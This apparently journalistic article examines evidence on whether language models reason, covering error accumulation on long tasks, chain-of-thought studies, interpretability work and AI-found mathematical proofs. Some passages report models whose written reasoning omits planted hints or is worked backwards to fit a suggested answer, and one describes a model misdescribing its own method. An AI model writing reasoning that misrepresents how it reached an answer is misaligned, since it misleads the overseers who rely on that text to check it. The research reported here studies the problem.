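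Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and part from the models' own errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors. A model trained to predict the most likely next text may follow a series of mistakes with another mistake.

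This effect can't reduce H, because H counts only flawless runs and a run with one error has already failed. It matters more in ordinary work, where someone could repair a single error if it didn't make the next one more likely.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models less likely to simply continue the text. The models also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

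Written working also let models complete much longer runs in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers without it. When models used written working and had to succeed 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula's assumptions held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps. Sinha and colleagues admit that this task is easier than some, because a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't need to finish one step before starting the next.

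Models can also correct themselves, as Claude sometimes did on Apple's medium-sized puzzles when it wrote a wrong solution first and a right one later. If a model with 99% step accuracy repaired nine out of ten errors in time, its effective error rate would be 0.1%. By the formula, its chance of success would then fall to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69.

Raju and Netrapalli reject constant, independent errors for a different reason: the resulting curve fits their data poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up over the length of the text, and the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2 and c is the length of the task, the formula simplifies to

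accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, it compares as follows with a constant step accuracy chosen to match it at length 100:

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, so a gradual process can produce a curve that looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

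The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, although a good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, since the formula worked again when the prompt imposed a single method. If so, some errors come from the choice of method rather than from carrying it out.

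### Models from GPT-5.5 on

The models Apple tested are all old now. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". Kambhampati gave a different explanation in the same article: he thinks Apple exposed the limit of the models' training (their inference horizon), and that newer models have extended it.

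A direct test would repeat Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, but no such test appears to be public. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which both came out before GPT-5.5. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the earlier GPT-5.4 on questions about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect up to the largest problem size in that series, 1,024, but it failed some problems in a separate test with longer chains.

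*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 a puzzle about a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a list of terms. Each term has a switch and three other positions in the row, and it is active if all four contain a 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are active.

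The model receives the first terms on the list and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to identify the next term. To do so, it works out what the known terms contribute to each row, removes that contribution, and finds the three positions that explain what is left. There are 220 possible answers. Koplow and colleagues made the problem longer by increasing the number of known terms:

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, with code |
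|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

These results contradict a broad version of Bubeck's claim, that modern models no longer collapse on long problems. They leave open a narrower version, that whatever made earlier models write less on Apple's hardest puzzles no longer affects newer ones.

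The models' success with code is also better evidence of understanding than writing a program for Tower of Hanoi, because Koplow and colleagues generated the rules at random and no training text would contain the answers. Small slips could account for much of the collapse without tools. With 127 known terms, a model has to check about 2,000 active switches across the 32 rows. A solver with a 99.8% chance of getting each check right would finish without an error only about 2% of the time.

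An experiment on smaller Qwen3 models supports the same conclusion. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with code, left the working program in the conversation and then switched off code execution. On the next step, accuracy was 0.4% or lower, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. The models couldn't carry out a correct method by writing tokens, even when the conversation contained it.

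### Slips and misunderstandings

People make mistakes on long sums too. If a bookkeeper adds 300 figures by hand and gets the wrong total, nobody concludes that she can't add. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, admitted that many people go wrong on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but said that this is why people invented computers and calculators. That is a good reason not to use a language model without tools for long calculations, but it shows only that the model is unreliable, not that it can't reason.

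The bookkeeper's mistakes are probably scattered, and she can find many of them by checking. Errors look less scattered in one of Apple's results, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made its first error before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten, because the top ten disks have to move to the same peg first. A solver that made errors at random would therefore last equally long on both, on average. Claude may have started the larger puzzle with a different method or worked through it less carefully, although with only 25 attempts per size, chance could explain some of the difference.

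Failure is stronger evidence of weak reasoning when the problem is short, as with three pairs in River Crossing, or when a solver goes wrong sooner on steps it has already shown it can do. When accuracy declines with length and running code restores it, as in Koplow and colleagues' test, poor execution is the better explanation. The distinction also matters to employers, because a calculator or program can prevent execution errors, but a model that chooses the wrong method will probably write the wrong program too.

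## The written chain of thought and the computation behind it

If a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer, a reader can use it to tell a slip in calculation from a wrong method. Researchers disagree about whether it does. People often run three separate claims together here, and each needs its own test:

| Claim about the chain of thought | Test |
|---|---|
| It helps the model answer correctly | Compare accuracy with and without it |
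| Its steps cause the answer | Change a step and see whether the answer changes |
| It truthfully reports how the model reached the answer | Compare it with what happens inside the model, or with an influence that researchers planted |

A written chain of thought can influence a model's answer, and even improve it, without describing the computation that produced the answer. In the same way, a knot in a handkerchief may remind someone of an errand without describing the errand.

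### Written steps and rows of dots

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the written chain of thought helps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition math problems. The model solved 45% when it had to answer at once and 90.6% when it could write out its reasoning first.

The language models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 gained nothing from writing a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found artificial tasks on which dots are enough. In their main task, a network gets a list of codes and must determine whether it contains three codes whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A small transformer trained from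 scratch failed at this when it had to answer immediately, but with dots before the answer it reached 100% accuracy, and 94% on a second artificial task. A reader learns nothing from the dots, but at each one the network can add a different pair of codes and then check for a third that completes the sum.

Dots can replace written steps only when those steps can be done in parallel, because even a very long row of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰, the limited class of problems it can solve without intermediate tokens. The network was also hard to train, learning to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions with independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough.

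Some newer commercial models gain from dots or similar filler without special training. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the answer, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. That is about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning, and counting to 3,000 did not help further, so most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems depends on what the model writes.

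*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what DeepSeek V3 computes at the dots, using the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the token that the network would predict from there. Some questions require the model to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On these questions, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

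Brauer and colleagues then copied the activity at the dots from one question into another to check that the model used it. In a simpler task with one remembered fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. A model can therefore do intermediate work that its text doesn't show.

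### Whether the steps cause the answer

The best-known figures on this claim come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They scored each step in a chain of thought as follows:

1. Stop the model after the step, make it answer immediately, and note the probability of the answer that it gave after its full chain of thought.
2. Change the numbers in the step slightly and measure again. The difference shows whether the model needs the step, given everything before it.
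3. Repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. This difference shows what the step contributes when the model can't rely on the rest.
4. Average the two differences, ignoring their signs.

If changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88%, and from 30% to 20% when the earlier steps are also wrong, the step's score is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that changing it shifts the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly destroyed it.

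Many steps therefore have little effect on the answer, though some affect it a great deal. The method may also miss some useful steps, because it makes the model answer right after each one. For example, "Let me try coordinates instead" would hardly affect an immediate answer, but it could change everything the model writes next.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided this problem by generating 50 continuations from each point in a chain of thought and counting how many reached the original answer. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed that share. In one geometry problem, a small Qwen3 model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, it attributed the possible error to the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer stayed the same. The second time, it checked the coordinates of one point and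 found a wrong sign, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were rare, but responses to hard olympiad-qualifying problems almost always contained at least one. Responses to easy school problems often had none.

A step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. A bookkeeper who never makes a mistake on paper has a 100% chance of getting the right total before she writes the first digit. No line of her working changes that chance, but she still couldn't do the sum without paper. The same distinction weakens Du and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models do better mainly because they have effectively solved more problems before they start to write. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B had a better-than-even chance of success from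 start to finish in 61% of responses, up from 24%. But its chance at the start already depends on the working it is about to write.

The causal role of written steps is much clearer on problems that need a long series of calculations. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model on long multiplication. The model was almost perfect when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the middle of 8493 × 7, the model continued from the new digit and wrote 59471 instead of 59451.

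The model did equally well after Zhu and colleagues removed all the words and kept only numbers and symbols. They compare the numbers to variables in a computer program, which store a value until a later line needs it. The comparison has limits, because the model sometimes ignored a stored value. When it multiplied by 1, for example, it tended to copy the other number, so changing a carried digit didn't affect the product.

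### Mazes solved with the wrong records

Natural language is too ambiguous for anyone to check a long chain of thought mechanically. Kambhampati's group therefore trained networks on a task where every intermediate step has an exact meaning. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the task was to solve mazes on a 30 by 30 grid with A*, a standard search method.

A* keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the number of moves made so far to the fewest that could remain if there were no walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total next. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). Moving to (1, 4) takes one move and leaves at least two, a total of 3. Moving to (0, 3) takes one and leaves at least four, a total of 5, so A* tries (1, 4) first. Its record contains a "create" line whenever it adds a cell to the list and a "close" line whenever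 it finishes with one.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes and solved each with A*, saving the record of the search and the path.
2. They trained a network with about 380 million weights from scratch on the mazes, the records and the paths, so that it would write a record before giving a path. They trained another on the mazes and paths alone.
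3. They swapped the records between mazes and trained a further network. Each maze still had its own correct path, but the record before it described the search of an unrelated maze.
4. They tested each network on 1,000 new mazes of several kinds. A program checked whether the path was legal, and a second program replayed the record line by line, looking for errors such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was not on the list.

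These are the shares of mazes for which each network found a legal path:

| Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Open caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped records never wrote a valid one, yet it did about as well as the network trained on correct records. Both did far better than the one trained without records. When the network trained on correct records solved a familiar maze, it also wrote a valid record 97.7% of the time. In a separate run with 50,000 training mazes, though, the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 88% on mazes as hard as those in training to 52% on the hardest.

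Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the records, again with 50,000 training mazes. Accuracy was 60 to 65% when a quarter, half or three quarters of the records were wrong, and higher when all were correct or all were swapped. They concluded that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the records valid more often. For a network trained on a different, looser kind of maze, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. The network in the table that was trained on swapped records improved its accuracy on familiar mazes from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever writing a valid record.

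The length of the text was also a poor guide to what the network was doing. On mazes like those in its training, the network wrote more when A* needed more steps. But on 100 trivial grids with open space between start and goal, where A* would have needed very few steps, the network solved only five and often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. It had learned to produce text that looked like A* on familiar mazes, but had not learned A* itself.

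*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper from Kambhampati's group, accepts that some intermediate tokens may mean what they appear to mean. It argues that users can't rely on this, because the tokens may resemble human reasoning simply because the model was trained on human text. The paper also describes an experiment in which people saw answers they could not check. Those who also saw the chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

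### From small networks to large ones

A small network trained only on mazes may not tell us much about a large language model. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all acknowledged that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems.

Valmeekam and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though it appears only in the appendix of their paper. They took Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 mazes with the records written as English sentences:

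| Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Open caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The meaning of the records did matter in the larger, pretrained model, which did better on all five kinds of maze tested when trained on correct records than on swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results consistent with the others because the model trained on swapped records improved greatly from its original 1.3% on familiar mazes. But training on paths alone improved it just as much, so the swapped records added nothing.

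The results with dots suggest why meaning mattered so little in the small networks. A network that learns to ignore an irrelevant record still gets thousands of extra tokens to work on the maze. This would also explain the dip with mixed records, because the network can't determine in advance whether what it has written is reliable. Nobody has tested this explanation by looking inside the maze networks, as Brauer and colleagues did with DeepSeek V3.

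Another difference is that the maze networks were trained to imitate the records of an outside program, whereas a reasoning model's training favours whatever text of its own led to correct answers. This rewards the model for using what it writes, but not for making it readable. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages truthful chains of thought.

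### Whether the text is a truthful report

Researchers can test truthfulness directly by planting an influence and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. For example, they might add to a question that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, a truthful account should mention the expert. Brauer and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that even reasoning models often omit such hints, and in some settings mention them less than 20% of the time.

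These tests show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive factor. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing any steps. Du and colleagues cite research indicating that a chain of thought tends to be more truthful when the model needs it to find the answer. Brauer and colleagues' results agree. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. When the model wrote a row of dots instead, the same values were spread across the row.

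Even a necessary and accurate step may not explain the computation behind it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, in a room with a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person will need in the next interval, but it doesn't have to record the thinking that produced each word, and the person could write in a private code.

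Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so a program needs the first five to compute 42: 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. Nobody could learn this rule just from seeing "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" on the board. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the board. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work equally well for the program but mislead any reader.

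This analogy explains how a text can cause an answer without truthfully reporting the process, but it doesn't settle whether real models use private codes. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may encourage models to use words and numbers in their usual sense. In the multiplications studied by Zhu and colleagues, a 4 written as a carry worked as an ordinary carry of 4. The analogy is also incomplete, because a person with no memory would gain nothing from a row of dots on the board, while newer models do benefit from such dots.

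More often, the text doesn't show which steps mattered. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the consequential steps by reading the text, the more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a model for this task made it much better at identifying the steps behind wrong answers, but it still did poorly on correct ones.

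Users often don't see the original text, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind OpenAI's unit distance proof, but the company had published only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which Kambhampati and colleagues cite, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

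A false explanation therefore doesn't prove that no reasoning took place. The comparison with the shoppers is imperfect, because they explained a choice they had already made, while a model writes its chain of thought before answering and can use it. Notes made during a calculation are a closer human equivalent. They leave out much of the thinking, but changing a number in them usually changes the result.

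### Tracing a computation inside the model

Since neither the text nor the answer settles what process produced it, some researchers study the network directly. This is difficult because a single node usually responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a way around the problem:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the network that are hardest to read. It imitates their output using "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".
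2. They run a prompt and draw a graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.
3. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing a feature or inserting another one, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which led to features for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed, so the model combined a two-step inference with something closer to association.

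In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". Training to predict one token at a time evidently had not prevented the model from preparing for a word several tokens away.

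The model added 36 and 59 by combining the results of two paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these give 95, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the method taught at school, carrying the 1. It seems to have learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of training.

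They also found a case where the model made up its written steps to fit an answer. Given a hard calculation and a suggested answer, the model worked backwards to find an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's own summary, compares this to the rhyme because the model started from the end both times. Doing so is useful when writing a poem, but here it made the derivation false.

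These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also small and not trained for long reasoning. In 2026, Brauer and colleagues extended the evidence to much larger models and different methods, though still on short problems.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines experimental models that pass lists of numbers from one run of the network to the next instead of writing words. It searched these numbers for the expected solution. In one school problem solved by a version of GPT-2, it found all three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The results suggest that such models usually follow the expected solution when they answer correctly.

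### Rules of thumb and orbits without gravity

Looking inside models has also produced evidence for the sceptics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced simple arithmetic in several language models to a small share of their nodes. Most of these nodes followed a narrow rule of thumb, such as responding when the result fell within a certain range. No single rule gave the answer, but many rules together usually favoured the right answer. The paper concluded that the models relied on neither memorised answers nor a general algorithm. Claude's addition seems to have similar parts, although two of its paths combine into a method that is exact when both are accurate.

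Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network must learn the underlying law to predict well. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits from millions of solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it on a small amount of data about the forces between the bodies and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The formula they recovered looked nothing like this, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

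This is good evidence against the argument that very accurate prediction must lead to understanding the underlying cause. It doesn't show that the network had no method, only that it lacked a law it could apply to a related question. Kepler predicted the orbits of planets decades before Newton explained them, and he was certainly reasoning. The network was small and was trained only on orbits, so a language model trained on physics textbooks might do better at the same task.

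### Which definitions of reasoning the findings meet

The inference from Dallas to Austin fits the most familiar definition of reasoning, which is reaching a conclusion through steps that follow from each other. The steps took place inside the network, and changing one changed the conclusion. Boghossian's stricter condition also requires the model to take one fact to justify another, and nothing in the experiment shows that it did.

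The evidence is mixed on whether these models meet the definition that requires a procedure that works for any content. When Texas was replaced with California, the model gave the right capital, so the second step did not work only for Texas. Zhu and colleagues' model also continued correctly from digits it had not generated. But it did not use some of those digits when a shortcut was available, and the arithmetic rules of thumb apply only to certain ranges of numbers. These models have parts of general procedures, and the parts they use depend on the problem.

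The maze network trained on swapped records solved 83.3% of familiar mazes, so it meets the definition based on multi-step success, although none of its written records was valid. Unlike Block's imaginary machine, this network is a real case in which success does not indicate the quality of the written steps. It might still have followed a sound method internally.

The evidence that models reason is weakest under Chollet's definition, the efficient learning of new skills. The studies of Claude and DeepSeek V3 examined skills that the models already had. Vafa and colleagues tested what a network could learn from a little new data, but its earlier success with orbits did not carry over to forces.

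## Original mathematics and whether training adds new ability

If language models only recombine solutions from their training data, they should fail on unsolved problems. This test works only if the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Seven months later, another OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that was undoubtedly open.

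### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates this with nine dots, which form eight such pairs when arranged in a line and 12 when arranged in a three-by-three grid. A large square grid gives about 2n pairs.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the coordinates are whole numbers, a point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². When the grid shrinks until that distance equals 1, there are almost 8n pairs. Larger grids contain distances that can be formed in even more ways, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are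 arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs.

The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into factors among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero. Adding it to any point gives a partner at unit distance.
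2. Erdős's grid gets more such steps by using more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved to ever richer number systems, in which the same primes split into more and more factors.
3. The richness of a number system is called its degree. As the degree rises, the number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially. If each increase multiplied the points by 1,000 and the partners by 2, each of n points would have about n^0.1 partners, which is enough to break the conjecture.
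4. The numbers must not thin out too much as the degree rises. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees an endless series of suitable systems.

The real exponent is much smaller than the one in that invented example. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, refined the argument to get δ = 0.014.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most parts of the proof to earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built series of number systems with stronger properties than the proof needs. Others had used such series to construct codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree of the number systems grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

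Sawin explains why people missed this. Repeating Erdős's method in any single richer system gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Most others believed the conjecture and probably spent their time trying to prove it.

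People contributed little to the search. OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one go. People then improved the writing with help from OpenAI's Codex. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had not relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A later Lean version, in *Beyond the Library* (2026), has 14,831 lines and takes two older theorems as given.

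### Three proofs from October and November

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method quickly finds a division with at least about 88% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

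The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes messages in which she said that the released proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The same release included a faster way to multiply matrices, which Aaronson describes as completely different from the approach behind earlier records.

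The Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's description of how it produced ten earlier results. The model first found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens for all ten. People then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated the proofs into Lean only after that. If OpenAI worked the same way in October, Lean played no part in the search for the Unique Games proof either.

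On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar calculations. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n-by-n table grows only polynomially with n. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with only polynomially many of these operations.

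Both proofs compress the calculation in a highly nontrivial way and finish with diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that mathematicians had developed for a closely related question. Both came with Lean versions. Aaronson describes no human part in the search. He also reports that three computer scientists posted a fast algorithm that day for connecting a network at the lowest cost. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas and that they had verified and simplified them.

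People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November. The hypothesis is about the error in a simple estimate of the number of primes up to n, which treats each number x as prime with probability 1/ln(x). Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. According to the hypothesis, this gap never grows much faster than √n.

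By his own account, Alpöge began with a simplified version of the problem and steered Anthropic's Claude towards a case in which he hoped to combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he considers a suggestion Claude made near the end decisive. Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean and no readable paper, so confidence in the proof rests on the checker, whatever role it played in the search. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

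### A wide search over known techniques

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still doubt that they took much insight. On this view, a model can draw on almost every published technique, try combinations without tiring and work in a field with ideal feedback, while we don't see its failures. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* gives a similar account of the unit distance result. According to the article, the model started from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

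Several mathematicians who checked the proof support parts of this view. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that Alon and colleagues would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. She also warns that a published success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In November, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several public AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, though none with a certificate had been.

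This doesn't clearly distinguish the models from mathematicians, who also try known techniques, abandon most attempts and publish the ones that work. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. Arul Shankar, who read the unit distance model's chain of thought, reports that the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one, a pattern that a person's notes might also show.

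The amount of searching matters, though. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, an expert without them would have to try up to 2^k possibilities, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. Blind search can therefore find only proofs that need very short hints. Finding harder proofs requires being good at guessing which ideas are promising, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight.

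Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed fairly short hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the old construction, and try number systems of increasing degree. He had been relieved that the model disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could more easily imagine a lucky search finding a counterexample than a proof. But he bet that AI would soon solve problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. The Unique Games proof, which uses an unfamiliar code, looks like such a case, although nobody has measured how long its hints would need to be.

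The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addresses a different doubt, that the famous problems AI solves are just the ones that happen to be easy for it. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that this was a reasonable question about earlier results, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign. This is a good reply to the worry about selection, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge chose the problem and the starting point.

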